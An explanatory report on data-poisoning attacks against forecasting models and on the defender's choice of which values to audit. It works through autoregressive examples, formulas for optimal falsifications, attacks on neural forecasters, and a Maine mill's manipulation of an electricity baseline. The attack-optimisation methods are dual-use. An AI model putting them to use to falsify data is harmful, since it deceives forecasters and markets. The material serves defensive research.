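# Stackelberg games between data poisoners and auditing forecasters

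## Forecasts, falsified data and the order of moves

In a data-poisoning game, a defender forecasts future values from data that an attacker may have falsified to change the forecast or a decision based on it. The defender can audit only some of the data. Auditing a value means checking it against an independent source and correcting it if it is false. Researchers in machine learning and security model this as a Stackelberg game in which the defender first commits to a forecasting model and an audit policy (the rule for choosing which values to audit), and the attacker then chooses what to falsify.

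The motives for falsifying data are mostly commercial. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) describes three cases. A trader in natural-gas futures profits when the other side of a contract misjudges next week's price, so the trader corrupts the figures on stored fuel or apparent demand that the other side's model uses. A hacker uses hijacked computers to send fake visits to a website because somebody forecasts its traffic in order to place advertisements. A paper mill switches on heaters or cuts production to shift a forecast of electricity demand.

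### Autoregressive models and a two-day example

An autoregressive (AR) model predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of the latest values. A model of order d uses the last d of them:

x(t) = θ₁·x(t−1) + θ₂·x(t−2) + … + θ_d·x(t−d)

The weights θ come from fitting the model to past data. Some versions add a constant, which drops out if x is the deviation from the series' average. To predict more than one step ahead, a forecaster can apply the formula recursively, treating each predicted value as if it had been observed and using it to predict the next.

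Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017), in *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, use an example small enough to work by hand. A forecaster knows a stock's price on Wednesday and Thursday and wants Friday and Saturday. The model is

Friday = 1.5 × Thursday − 1.0 × Wednesday

Saturday = 1.5 × Friday − 1.0 × Thursday

Saturday's formula contains Friday's forecast. Substituting the first line into the second gives 1.5 × (1.5 × Thursday − Wednesday) − Thursday, which simplifies to 1.25 × Thursday − 1.5 × Wednesday. Both forecasts now depend on the two known prices alone, and their weights form the forecast matrix M:

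| | Weight on Wednesday | Weight on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Friday's forecast | −1 | 1.5 |
| Saturday's forecast | −1.5 | 1.25 |

Suppose the price was 2 above its average on Wednesday and 4 above it on Thursday. The model then predicts 4 above average for Friday and 2 above for Saturday. If someone falsely reports Thursday's price as 5 above average, the forecasts rise by 1.5 and 1.25, to 5.5 and 3.25. These changes form the Thursday column of M. Adding a false unit to Wednesday's price instead would change the forecasts by −1 and −1.5, the Wednesday column. In a linear model, a falsification a changes the forecast by Ma whatever the true data are, so an attacker can calculate its effect before knowing them.

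The weights make the arithmetic easy but are not very realistic. They lie exactly on the boundary of stationarity, so a disturbance oscillates forever without fading, whereas forecasters usually use only models in which disturbances die out.

### Poisoned inputs and poisoned histories

The false Thursday price is an example of input poisoning, in which the attacker falsifies the recent values that go into a fitted model but leaves the model alone. In training poisoning, the attacker falsifies the history from which the defender fits the model, so the weights come out wrong, perhaps 1.2 and −0.6 where accurate data would have given 1.5 and −1.0. This damage lasts longer, because bad weights distort every forecast until somebody refits the model on better data, whereas a two-value model stops using Thursday's price once Friday's and Saturday's prices are in.

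Researchers use "poisoning" differently. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, reserve the term for attacks on training data and call changes made during operation "evasion". Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Boundaries*, apply it to altered histories that an attacker feeds into an already trained forecaster of wireless traffic, which is input poisoning in this report's terms.

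FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), a decision of the US energy regulator, describes a real case that came close to training poisoning. Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine, joined a scheme that paid customers to reduce their use of grid electricity. The grid operator measured each reduction against a baseline, an estimate of what the customer would otherwise have used, and computed a newcomer's baseline from its first five business days. On those five days in July 2007, the mill ran one of its own generators at lower output during programme hours and bought the difference, which raised its draw from the grid from about 16 to about 19 megawatts and cost it roughly $10,000. It then went back to normal operation and collected $379,016 over some seven months for reductions that, FERC found, it never made. In the settlement approved by FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent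 Agreement* (2016), the mill neither admitted nor denied the allegations and agreed to a $5 million penalty.

The baseline was a plain average, not an AR model, but it had the same weakness because it relied on a short history that the interested party could shape. The case also shows a limit of auditing. The five days misled the operator because they were unrepresentative, but the meter readings were correct. The mill really did draw that power, so checking each reading against a second meter would have found no errors.

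### Leaders, followers and simultaneous moves

Stackelberg games are named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed markets with a first mover in 1934. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) give the general form in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. A leader picks an action x, and a follower learns x and picks its best response, w*(x). The leader can anticipate this response, so it chooses the x that gives it the best outcome after the follower responds. The resulting pair, x and w*(x), is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

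In a simultaneous game neither side sees the other's choice, and the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is a best response to the other's. This can differ a good deal from the Stackelberg solution. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference with a small game. The leader chooses a row, the follower chooses a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

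| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader plays a, which gives the leader more than b against either column. The follower answers with c, and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits in advance to b, which would be a mistake in the simultaneous game, the follower chooses d and the leader gets 2. The leader can also commit to a coin toss between a and b. The follower then expects 0.5 from either column, and if the follower breaks the tie by playing d, the leader averages 2.5. A *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. This assumption helps the leader only slightly, since the leader could play b slightly more than half the time and give the follower a strict reason to prefer d.

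A leader who can commit to random choices never does worse than in the simultaneous game. The leader could always announce the Nash strategy, and if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, the follower's best response leaves the leader at least as well off as in that game. A leader limited to fixed choices has no such guarantee. In the two-day example, a defender who announces a Thursday audit invites a false Wednesday price, and would then much rather have audited Wednesday. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) contains a parallel case with two sensor placements, in which the defender would gain by switching to the other placement once the attacker has responded to the first, but commitment rules out the switch.

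When one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, and both may randomise, the two solutions give the same result. Poisoning games often don't meet the first condition. A gas trader, for example, wants a particular price forecast and harms the other side's forecast to get it.

### Why assume a well-informed attacker

In their 2017 paper, Alfeld and colleagues assume "no security through obscurity", meaning that the defender publishes both the model and the chosen defence, and the attacker studies them. Few forecasters would publish these willingly, but the assumption is still reasonable, partly because such secrets are hard to keep.

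An AR model leaks through its own forecasts. Continue the example one more day, and the model predicts −1 for Sunday. An outsider who sees the forecasts 4, 2 and −1, knows that Thursday's price was 4, and knows that the model uses two past values can write down two equations:

2 = 4θ₁ + 4θ₂

−1 = 2θ₁ + 4θ₂

Subtracting one from the other gives θ₁ = 1.5, so θ₂ = −1. Alfeld and colleagues made the same point in 2016 with different numbers. In other cases the rules are public, or the attacker can ask. The baseline formula in the Maine case was in the grid operator's manual. According to FERC, the mill confirmed with the firm that had enrolled it that having offers accepted every day would freeze its baseline at the inflated level.

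If a defender has limited the damage that the most harmful possible falsification can do, an attacker who knows less cannot exceed that limit. A defender who prepares only for a well-informed attacker with one particular aim has no such guarantee, because an ignorant attacker may do something more harmful by accident.

Rios Insua and colleagues are sceptical of the stronger versions of this assumption. They argue that attackers almost never know everything about a system, except perhaps when they are insiders, and they doubt that each side knows the other's costs and aims when both have reason to hide them. They accept, however, that full knowledge is a useful assumption when the defender moves first, since the attacker then has time to watch the system and learn. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the follower in a Stackelberg game, here the attacker, needs to know only what the leader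 has committed to, while a player in a simultaneous game must work out the opponent's strategy from the opponent's aims. The defender has the harder task of predicting the attacker's response.

### The sequence of moves

With an audit included, the game runs as follows:

1. The defender commits to a model and an audit policy.
2. The attacker observes the model, some or all of the policy, and the honest data.
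3. The attacker falsifies some values, within whatever limits apply.
4. The audit restores the true value wherever it finds a false one.
5. The defender makes the forecast, and each side bears its losses.

Alfeld and colleagues describe the fourth step slightly differently, with the attacker unable to lie on days the defender inspects. Both versions give the same forecast, because the true value enters the model either way.

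The audit has to come before the forecast, or before the payout. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that French police began investigating suspected tampering with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in April 2026, after a user of the betting site Polymarket staked $119 on an unusually warm day in Paris and made $21,398. No other weather station in the area had recorded the temperature spike. Technicians from the French weather service examined the data and inspected the station, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), and the service then filed a complaint. This was effectively an audit, but it came after the payout. The sensor reading settled the bet directly rather than feeding a forecast, but the incentive to falsify it was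 of the same kind.

Losses need a definition. Write x for the honest data and b for whatever falsification survives the audit. The defender forecasts M(x + b) where honest data would have given Mx, so the forecast is off by Mb. A common measure of the defender's loss is the sum of the squared entries of Mb. If the defender audits Wednesday and the attacker adds 1 to Thursday, the loss is 1.5² + 1.25², or about 3.81. (Whether Wednesday was the right day to audit is a separate problem.)

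This loss compares the forecast with the one that honest data would have produced, not with Friday's actual price, so the defender may never find out how large it was. Suppose Friday's price is 5. The poisoned forecast of 5.5 missed by 0.5, and the honest forecast of 4 would have missed by 1, so the attack made the defender look more accurate that day. Ordinary forecasting error hides the harm, and the defender can't separate the two without the honest data, which the attacker has replaced. An audit that catches a false value proves that someone attempted an attack, but it does not show whether the values it did not cover are honest.

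### What distinguishes one game from another

The answer depends partly on whether the attacker falsifies inputs or history. When the attacker falsifies inputs to a linear model, the effect is Ma, which takes only a few multiplications to compute. When the attacker falsifies the history, the effect passes through the fitting procedure, so the attacker has to predict which weights the defender will arrive at. The order of moves is also less obvious with falsified history. Lu and colleagues mostly treat the attacker as the leader, since the poisoned data exist before the defender trains on them, but they consider the reverse order realistic too. In their experiments on neural networks, the order made a significant difference to the results. A defender who fixes the fitting method and the audit policy before the data arrive is the leader again.

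The outcome also depends on how much the attacker sees of a random audit. Suppose the defender tosses a coin to decide whether to audit Wednesday or Thursday. If the attacker learns the result, they can falsify the other day's data, and the randomness achieves nothing. If the attacker knows only the odds, any false value has an even chance of being corrected. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows only the odds. According to *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016), this is because an attacker can learn from past patrols how often guards visit each place, but has to plan the attack before the defender draws the day's assignment. The same paper recommends Nash equilibrium for attackers who do little surveillance, because a commitment cannot influence an attacker who does not observe it.

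Games also differ in whether they penalize the attacker for being caught. The 2017 model of Alfeld and colleagues has no penalty. The inspected value is correct, and the attacker can falsify the rest. A penalty makes every false value risky. The Maine mill spent about $10,000 to gain $379,016, and the eventual penalty was $5 million. If the mill had foreseen that it would pay this penalty and repay the gain, and had cared only about expected profit, a detection chance of about 7 per cent would have been enough to make the scheme not worth trying.

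## The attacker's best response to a known forecaster

Suppose the defender has published a fitted model and audits nothing. The attacker's best response is then the solution to an optimisation problem, which Alfeld and colleagues set out in their 2016 paper. Earlier work on intelligent adversaries had mostly dealt with classification and regression, such as spammers trying to get past a filter. Here the attacker has a target t, a list of the forecasts they would like the defender to make, and chooses the falsification that brings the forecasts as close to t as their resources allow. Alfeld and colleagues call this an attractive attack. (In a repulsive attack, the attacker pushes the forecast as far as possible from its honest value.)

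In the two-day example, the honest prices of 2 and 4 give forecasts of 4 for Friday and 2 for Saturday. Suppose the attacker wants 5 and 3. The gap between the target and the honest forecast, t − Mx, is (1, 1). With no limits on lying, the attacker can solve two equations in two unknowns and finds that it should understate Wednesday's price by 0.25 and overstate Thursday's by 0.5. This raises Friday's forecast by 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 and Saturday's by 0.375 + 0.625 = 1. Understating Wednesday's price raises both forecasts because that price has a negative weight in each.

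### Budgets and effort costs

Alfeld and colleagues model three kinds of limits on real attackers, one for each of their stories. The hacker has a per-step budget of at most β fake visits a day from the hijacked computers, and can't remove real visits. The gas trader has a total budget of β to spread across any of the days, and can inflate past figures but not deflate them. The paper mill has no fixed limit and can push its electricity use up or down, but it pays for the power or loses production, and the cost rises faster than the size of the change. Alfeld and colleagues approximate this soft cost with the square of the change.

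These limits change the attack in the example. An attacker who can only inflate prices can't lower Wednesday's figure, so the best option is to leave it unchanged and add 0.72 to Thursday's, which raises the forecasts by 1.08 and 0.90. If the attacker also has a total budget of 0.5, the best option is to add all of it to Thursday's figure, which raises the forecasts by only 0.75 and 0.625.

With a soft cost, the attacker chooses the falsification a that minimises

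‖M(x + a) − t‖² + k‖a‖²

where ‖·‖² means the sum of squared entries and k sets the price of effort. Setting the derivative to zero gives

a = (M′M + kI)⁻¹ M′(t − Mx)

where M′ is M with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix. Statisticians will recognise the formula from ridge regression, which shrinks estimates towards zero in the same way. With k = 1 and a gap of (1, 1), the attacker changes Wednesday's price by −0.30 and Thursday's by 0.36. The forecasts rise by 0.84 and 0.90, so the attacker gets most of the desired effect for about 30 per cent less effort than the exact solution would take. The Wednesday lie is larger than before, even though lying now costs something. Squared costs make one big lie more expensive than two medium ones, so the attacker shifts some of the work from Thursday to Wednesday.

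Hard budgets don't allow a formula like this, but the problem is still easy. Multiplying out the first term gives

a′M′Ma − 2(t − Mx)′Ma + ‖t − Mx‖²

The last part doesn't depend on a. The rest is a quadratic function of a, and the budgets are linear inequalities such as 0 ≤ a ≤ β, so the attacker's problem is a quadratic program. It is also convex, meaning that any attack that can't be improved by small adjustments is the best attack overall. Ordinary software solves it quickly. The attacker can also give some days more weight than others without making the problem harder.

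Alfeld and colleagues chose squared loss partly for this convenience, but it doesn't suit every motive. A gas trader who profits from a low forecast has no reason to stop at a target. If the trader's profit rises in proportion to the error and the trader has a total budget, the best attack is to use the whole budget on the single past value that moves the forecast most. A target makes more sense when the attacker needs a particular number, or fears that an extreme forecast would make the defender suspicious.

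### Targets out of reach

In the two-day example, an attacker with enough budget can reach any pair of forecasts. This is no longer true when the defender also forecasts Sunday. The model computes Sunday as 1.5 × Saturday − Friday, so forecasts of 5 for Friday and 3 for Saturday force a Sunday forecast of −0.5. An attacker who wants 5, 3 and 0, each 1 above the honest forecast, can get no closer than 4.88, 3.18 and −0.12.

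In general, if a model uses d past values, the attacker can choose only d numbers, however many days the model forecasts. The first d forecasts determine all later ones. Alfeld and colleagues call the distance between the target and the closest reachable forecast the attacker's "disappointment". Even an unlimited budget doesn't remove this distance, and a tight budget leaves the forecast further from the target.

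This gives the defender only limited protection, because the model restricts the shape of the false forecast but not its size, and an attacker who cares about one or two days can ignore the other days.

### How much the best attack gains

Alfeld and colleagues compared the optimal attack with two simpler ones to see whether finding the optimum is worth the effort. The random attacker tries 100 random falsifications and keeps the best. The greedy attacker starts with the latest value, which directly enters the most forecasts. It makes the best change to that value alone, then works back through the earlier values one at a time.

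The first test used four randomly drawn AR(5) models, each forecasting seven steps ahead, with 1,000 random targets per model. The attackers could change each of the five inputs by up to one third in either direction, in a series whose random shocks had a standard deviation of 1. The optimal attack necessarily did best, but its lead varied from model to model, and the paper says it was unclear whether the gain was significant. The second test drew 1,000 different models and tried one target on each. The greedy and random attackers both did much worse than the optimal one, and greedy did only slightly better than random, so four models were evidently too few to judge by. The results also had long tails, and the comparison leaves out the worst 5 per cent of cases.

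The third test used US natural gas prices for 2014. Alfeld and colleagues fitted an AR(5) model to the prices, measured as deviations from their average, and forecast ten trading days. One attacker wanted spikes of 0.15 on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted dips of the same size. Both cared much less about the other days. They could only raise the five past values used as inputs, by at most 0.1 in total.

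The attacker who wanted spikes came very close to the best reachable forecast. The attacker who wanted dips produced the second dip but fell short on the first. The model could produce a forecast with both dips, so the shortfall came from the constraints on the attack. An attacker who can only add to past values can lower a forecast only through inputs with negative weights.

The gas test shows that a small falsification can distort a realistic model, but it doesn't show that a trader could carry it out. The attackers altered past settlement prices, which anyone in the market can look up. The figures on stored fuel and demand in the paper's scenario would be easier to falsify, but the test didn't use them.

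Alfeld and colleagues then asked what happens as the budget shrinks, which a defender might bring about through heavier punishments or more diligent inspection. They returned to the gas series with 1,000 different targets and reduced the per-step budget from 0.5 to zero. With a generous budget, the greedy attack was close to optimal. As the budget tightened, the greedy attack caught up with the optimal one and the random attack closed some of the gap, until all three were the same at zero. A defender who restricts the budget therefore needs to worry less about how clever the attacker is.

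The first cuts may achieve nothing, though. In the two-day example, with a target 1 above both honest forecasts, an attacker who can change each price by up to 0.5 in either direction hits the target exactly. Any budget above that is spare, and taking it away does no harm to the attacker. Below it the attacker's loss grows at an increasing rate:

| Limit on each change | Rise in Friday's forecast | Rise in Saturday's forecast | Attacker's remaining loss |
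|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| 0.125 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The same pattern holds for any problem of this type, because the attacker's smallest achievable loss is a convex function of the budget. An audit is more drastic than a general cut because it reduces the budget for one value to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

### Attacking one day at a time

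So far the attacker has seen both honest prices before falsifying either. This suits someone who rewrites the books at the end of the week, but the hacker has to decide on Wednesday how many visits to fake that day. Alfeld and colleagues left this case for later work, noting only that such an attacker can do no better than one who sees everything first. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026), which is about rigged leaderboards, distinguishes three kinds of attacker. The weakest choose each false value before the honest one exists. Others see the honest value but must act before the next one arrives, and the strongest see the whole sequence, including future values.

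Acting early doesn't always put the attacker at a disadvantage. If they want to raise both forecasts by 1 above their honest values, the gap is (1, 1) whatever Thursday's price is, so they can plan both lies in advance. But if they want forecasts of exactly 5 and 3, the right lie on Wednesday depends on a price they haven't seen yet.

Take the second case, with the soft cost k = 1, and suppose that on Wednesday the attacker expects Thursday's price to be 4. They can work backwards from Thursday. If they have already changed Wednesday's price by w, and Thursday's honest price comes in e above expectations, the best change to Thursday's price is

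0.57 + 0.70w − 0.79e

The attacker knows that the forecaster will follow this rule, so they can work out the best w, which is −0.30. They would choose the same w if they were certain that Thursday's price would be 4. They therefore report Wednesday's price as 1.70 instead of 2.

Now suppose Thursday's price is 5. The honest forecasts would have been 5.5 and 3.25, already above the target. With hindsight, the attacker would have reported Wednesday's price almost truthfully, as 2.07, and Thursday's as 4.83. But they have already understated Wednesday's price, so they have to report 4.57 for Thursday. The forecasts are then 5.15 and 3.16, about as close to the target as they would have been with hindsight, but the effort cost is eight times as high. Most of that cost comes from understating Wednesday's price, when a slight overstatement would have been better, and then understating Thursday's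 price by more to compensate.

This calculation is a two-step case of the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a method engineers use to keep a machine on course with little effort. The equations of motion are linear and the objective is quadratic. The method starts with the last day, finds the best action as a linear function of the situation, substitutes that rule into the problem for the day before, and works back to the first day. The attacker can compute the rules for every day before the attack begins, and later surprises change only the actions those rules produce.

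Chen and Zhu (2020) used this method to attack forecasters in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*. Their attacker wants a series of forecasts to follow a target path, with as little effort as possible. Like the paper mill when it switches on its heaters, this attacker changes the world itself, and the defender observes it correctly.

Unlike a false report, a real change carries forward into later values. Suppose actual prices in the two-day example follow the model. If the attacker falsely adds 1 to Wednesday's price, the forecasts change by −1 and −1.5. If the attacker instead buys enough stock to raise the actual price by 1 on Wednesday, Thursday's price rises by 1.5 as a result, and the forecasts move in the opposite direction, by +1.25 and +0.375. An attacker who changes real values therefore has to plan for the later effects of each action,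 as LQR does. As in the Maine case, an audit of this kind of attack would find no false values.

LQR requires linear equations, so when the environment or the forecaster is nonlinear, Chen and Zhu use model predictive control (MPC). The attacker plans several steps ahead with the best available model, carries out only the first step, observes what happens and plans again. Replanning takes more computation but lets the attacker correct errors as they appear.

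Both versions assume that the attacker knows how the environment behaves and how the defender forecasts. For an attacker who doesn't, Chen and Zhu estimate the unknown equations from observed behaviour (system identification) and then run MPC on the estimates. Their attacks were effective in experiments, but an attacker with little data may start from poor estimates and waste effort.

### Later attacks on neural forecasters

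Much of the recent work replaces the AR model with a neural network, but the attacker's aim is often the same. *Fre-CW* (2025) defines a targeted attack as one that brings the model's output as close as possible to a preset sequence, which is the same as an attractive attack. The problem is no longer a convex quadratic program, so attackers typically follow the gradient, changing the inputs step by step in whichever direction helps most, with no guarantee of finding the best attack.

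Many of these methods also design the attack for each forecast separately. A forecaster that uses the last 96 values will use Wednesday's value in 96 successive forecasts, and such an attack may give Wednesday a different false value each time. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that an attacker cannot keep changing a value that is already on record. They required one false value per time step, within 10 per cent of the true one, and designed an attack for that rule. On electricity consumption data, it raised the mean squared error of four neural forecasters by 25.7 per cent on average, compared with 8.4 per cent for the best of the older methods adapted to the same rule. However, the new attack chooses each false value using later values, including the outcomes that the model is trying to forecast. A day-by-day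 attacker would not have those values, so the results are better read as a limit on what such an attacker might do.

*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the hacker's situation. Its attacker sees only a recent window of household electricity data and falsifies the data at fewer than 10 per cent of time steps, choosing those where the forecaster gives an unusually wide range for its prediction. The forecasting error at the attacked steps was up to 2.42 times as large as under an attack that ignored the range's width. Some of that difference may not come from the falsification, because forecasts tend to be worse at such moments anyway.

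*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six large forecasting models trained on many kinds of series so that users can apply them to new data without refitting. The attackers tried to flip, stretch or tilt the forecast, or to shift part of it, under limits on both the size of each change and the share of values they could alter. Small changes were often enough. Altering the whole forecast was easier than altering only part of it, so with these models, as with the AR model, some shapes of false forecast are harder to produce than others.

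Larger budgets brought the forecasts closer to the target up to a point, then sometimes pushed them further away. This happened because the search was imperfect, since an attacker who solved the problem exactly could leave the extra budget unused. Longer histories made the models more accurate on honest data but also gave the attacker more values to change. In one test with half the values open to attack, lengthening the history from 128 to 512 values raised the error more than sevenfold. The values closest to the forecast period were consistently the most sensitive.

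## Choosing which value to inspect

A defender usually doesn't know the attacker's target, and so can't predict which values the attacker will falsify. Alfeld and colleagues (2017) show how to choose which values to inspect anyway, by preparing for the most harmful falsification that the attacker's limits allow. In the two-day example, with one inspection available, this means inspecting Thursday's value, which cuts the worst possible loss from 6.92 to 3.25.

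### The defender's problem

The defender chooses an action β from a finite list, such as inspecting Wednesday or inspecting Thursday. Each action leaves the attacker a set of possible falsifications, A(β). The attacker sees the model f, the action β and the honest data x, and then picks a*, the falsification a in A(β) that minimises

L(f(x + a) − t) + g(a)

Here t is the target, L measures how far the forecast is from t, and g is the cost of effort. L is zero if the forecast equals t and positive otherwise.

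The defender knows the attacker's limits, and therefore A(β), but not t, L or g. The defender doesn't know x either, since anyone who had the honest data could simply undo the attack. So the defender assumes the worst about all four and chooses β to minimise

the maximum over x, t, L and g of D(f(x + a*) − f(x))

where D is the defender's loss from the change in the forecast. This is a bilevel problem, because the attacker's optimisation sits inside the defender's. Solving it directly would mean searching through every conceivable target, loss function and cost of effort.

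### Replacing every attacker with one

Alfeld and colleagues prove that the defender can skip this search. The bilevel problem has the same solution as a simpler one, in which the defender chooses β to minimise

the maximum over x, and over a in A(β), of D(f(x + a) − f(x))

The attacker in this version has no target and makes the repulsive attack that moves the forecast furthest. This is a minimax problem, in which one side minimises what the other maximises.

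For the proof, fix an action β and some honest data x. Let e₁ be the worst loss in the bilevel problem and e₂ the worst loss in the minimax problem.

1. e₁ is no larger than e₂. Whatever the attacker wants, the chosen falsification a* belongs to A(β), and e₂ is the largest loss that anything in A(β) can cause.
2. e₂ is no larger than e₁. Call the most harmful falsification r, and imagine an attacker whose target happens to be f(x + r), whose effort costs nothing, and who measures distance from the target with the defender's own loss D. This attacker can hit the target exactly by choosing r. Another falsification might hit it too, but only by producing the same forecast, which harms the defender just as much. So this attacker causes a loss of e₂, and the bilevel problem already allows for such an attacker.

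The two losses are therefore equal for every β and every x, so the same action is best in both problems. Alfeld and colleagues call the imagined opponent a "phantom" attacker. The phantom plays a zero-sum game, unlike a real attacker with a target.

### The worst attack on a linear forecaster

For a linear forecaster, f(x + a) − f(x) equals Ma whatever the honest data x are, so the defender can choose which value to inspect before any data arrive. The remaining task is to find the permitted falsification a that makes Ma largest.

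This is harder than finding the best attractive attack. A repulsive attacker looks for the highest point the limits allow, and the edge may have many separate high points, so small adjustments no longer lead reliably to the answer. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Alfeld and colleagues avoid the difficulty by giving the loss and the attacker's limit matching quadratic forms.

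The loss is (Ma)′W(Ma), where the matrix W lets the defender count some days' errors more than others'. The limit is a′Ca ≤ c². This confines the falsification to an ellipse (an ellipsoid with more than two values), which may allow bigger lies on some days than on others. Both W and C are positive definite, so each has a kind of square root: W = V′V and C = G′G. The solution then takes four steps:

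1. Rewrite the loss as ‖VMa‖² and the limit as ‖Ga‖ ≤ c.
2. Define u = Ga/c, so that a = cG⁻¹u. The limit becomes ‖u‖ ≤ 1, and the ellipse has turned into a circle.
3. Substitute for a. The loss is now c²‖VMG⁻¹u‖².
4. Find the u of length 1 that the matrix VMG⁻¹ stretches most. The amount of stretching is the matrix's largest singular value, σ₁, and the direction is the matching right singular vector, s₁.

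The worst attack is therefore a = cG⁻¹s₁, and it causes a loss of c²σ₁². σ₁ is easy to compute because the largest singular value of any matrix Z is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of Z′Z, as the textbook chapter *Norms and Condition Numbers* explains. A 2016 workshop version of the same work, *Optimal Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks* by Alfeld, Barford and Zhu, gives the worst loss as cσ₁, without the square, but this doesn't change the ranking of inspections.

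In the two-day example, let the loss be the sum of squared changes in the two forecasts, and let the squares of the two lies add up to at most 1. Then V and G are identity matrices, and

M′M =

| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 3.25 | −3.375 |
| Thursday | −3.375 | 3.8125 |

The eigenvalues are 6.92 and 0.14, so the worst loss is 6.92. The attacker causes it by understating Wednesday's price by 0.68 and overstating Thursday's by 0.74, or by doing the reverse. With honest prices of 2 and 4, the first attack raises the forecasts from 4 and 2 to 5.78 and 3.94. Wednesday's weights are negative, so the two changes reinforce each other. If the attacker instead raised both prices by 0.71, which also uses up the limit, the effects would mostly cancel and the loss would be only 0.16.

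For large matrices, Alfeld and colleagues suggest the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by M′M until its direction settles. Starting from a lie about Thursday alone, two multiplications give the ratio between the two lies to within 0.1 per cent.

### What an inspection removes

An inspection forces one entry of a to zero, so the matching column of M no longer affects the loss. The defender deletes each column in turn, computes the largest singular value of the remaining matrix, and inspects the day whose column gives the smallest result when deleted. With two inputs, deleting one column leaves a single column, and the worst loss is the sum of its squared entries.

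| Inspected day | Worst attack | Change in Friday's and Saturday's forecasts | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wednesday −0.68, Thursday +0.74 | +1.78, +1.94 | 6.92 |
| Wednesday | Thursday +1 | +1.5, +1.25 | 3.81 |
| Thursday | Wednesday −1 | +1, +1.5 | 3.25 |

Inspecting Thursday is slightly better, but a modest change in the defender's priorities makes Wednesday better. If Saturday's squared error counts double, the worst loss is 5.50 after inspecting Thursday and 5.38 after inspecting Wednesday.

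Alfeld and colleagues encode the inspection of day i by setting row i and column i of G⁻¹ to zero. In their experiments G is the identity matrix, so this has the same effect as deleting the column. Zeroing can give the wrong answer when the limit on the attacker's lies ties the days together. Suppose the limit is w² + wt + t² ≤ 1, where w and t are the lies about Wednesday and Thursday, and C is the matrix of this quadratic form. An attacker who can't touch Thursday can change Wednesday's price by at most 1, but zeroing G⁻¹ gives 1.12 if G is the symmetric square root of C, and other square roots give other answers. Deleting the row and column from C before taking the square root avoids the problem.

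The guarantee is also pessimistic. Without inspection, the previous section's attacker, who wanted both forecasts to rise by 1 and faced a soft penalty for effort, moved them by 0.84 and 0.90. The resulting loss was about 1.5, well below 6.92.

Inspecting Thursday minimizes the worst-case loss, since no attacker within the limit can then cause a loss above 3.25, but inspecting Wednesday is better against some attackers. For example, an attacker might want to raise Saturday's forecast by 1 and leave Friday's unchanged. If the defender inspects Thursday, this attacker understates Wednesday's price by 0.46 and causes a loss of 0.69. If the defender inspects Wednesday, the attacker overstates Thursday's price by 0.33 and causes a loss of only 0.41. A defender who knew this target would therefore inspect Wednesday.

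### Ten futures markets

Alfeld and colleagues tested the method on daily settlement prices from ten futures markets, including gold, silver, natural gas, rough rice, the Russian ruble and the NASDAQ 100. For each market they fitted an AR(5) model to about a month of prices, measured as deviations from their average, and forecast seven days ahead. The attacker could change all five inputs, provided the squares of the changes summed to at most 1, and the defender could inspect one day's value.

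The best inspection reduced the worst-case loss by between 78 per cent, for the ruble, and just over 97 per cent, for silver. These percentages don't depend on the attacker's limit, because c² multiplies the loss both with and without an inspection. In all ten markets, the best day to inspect was the last one, which also had the largest weight in the model.

The reductions are much larger than the 53 per cent in the two-day example, probably because tomorrow's price is usually close to today's, so a model fitted to prices relies heavily on the latest value. If the two-day model had weights of 0.9 and 0.05 instead of 1.5 and −1.0, inspecting Thursday would cut the worst loss by 99.7 per cent, since Wednesday's price would hardly matter. The benefit should be smaller for a defender who forecasts something less persistent. A month of prices is very little data for estimating five weights, so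 the fitted models and the percentages are rough.

### Why simple rules fail

The futures results suggest two shortcuts for the defender. One is to always inspect the day with the largest weight, since its value has the greatest effect on the first forecast. The other is to always inspect the last day, since its value directly enters several forecasts, while the oldest value directly enters only the first.

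To test these rules, Alfeld and colleagues generated 10,000 AR(5) models by drawing each weight from a standard normal distribution and discarding any that weren't stationary. Inspecting the day with the largest weight was optimal in about 55 per cent of the models, and inspecting the last day was optimal in about 49 per cent. Neither choice was optimal in about 24 per cent.

The two rules are more reliable when they pick the same day. They did so in about 31 per cent of the models, and their shared choice was optimal in about 29 per cent of all models, so it was right more than nine times in ten. When they disagreed, the largest-weight rule was right in fewer than two cases in five, and the last-day rule in fewer than one in three. The paper doesn't report how much extra loss a wrong choice caused, which could be small because two days may be nearly equally good to inspect.

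A model with two inputs shows how both rules can fail. Thursday's price affects Saturday's forecast both through Friday's forecast, with weight θ₁², and directly, with weight θ₂. If θ₂ is negative, the two effects partly cancel. With θ₁ = 0.7 and θ₂ = −0.65, they add up to 0.49 − 0.65 = −0.16. Both rules choose Thursday, because it has the larger weight and is the last day. But the worst loss is 0.63 if Thursday is inspected and only 0.52 if Wednesday is.

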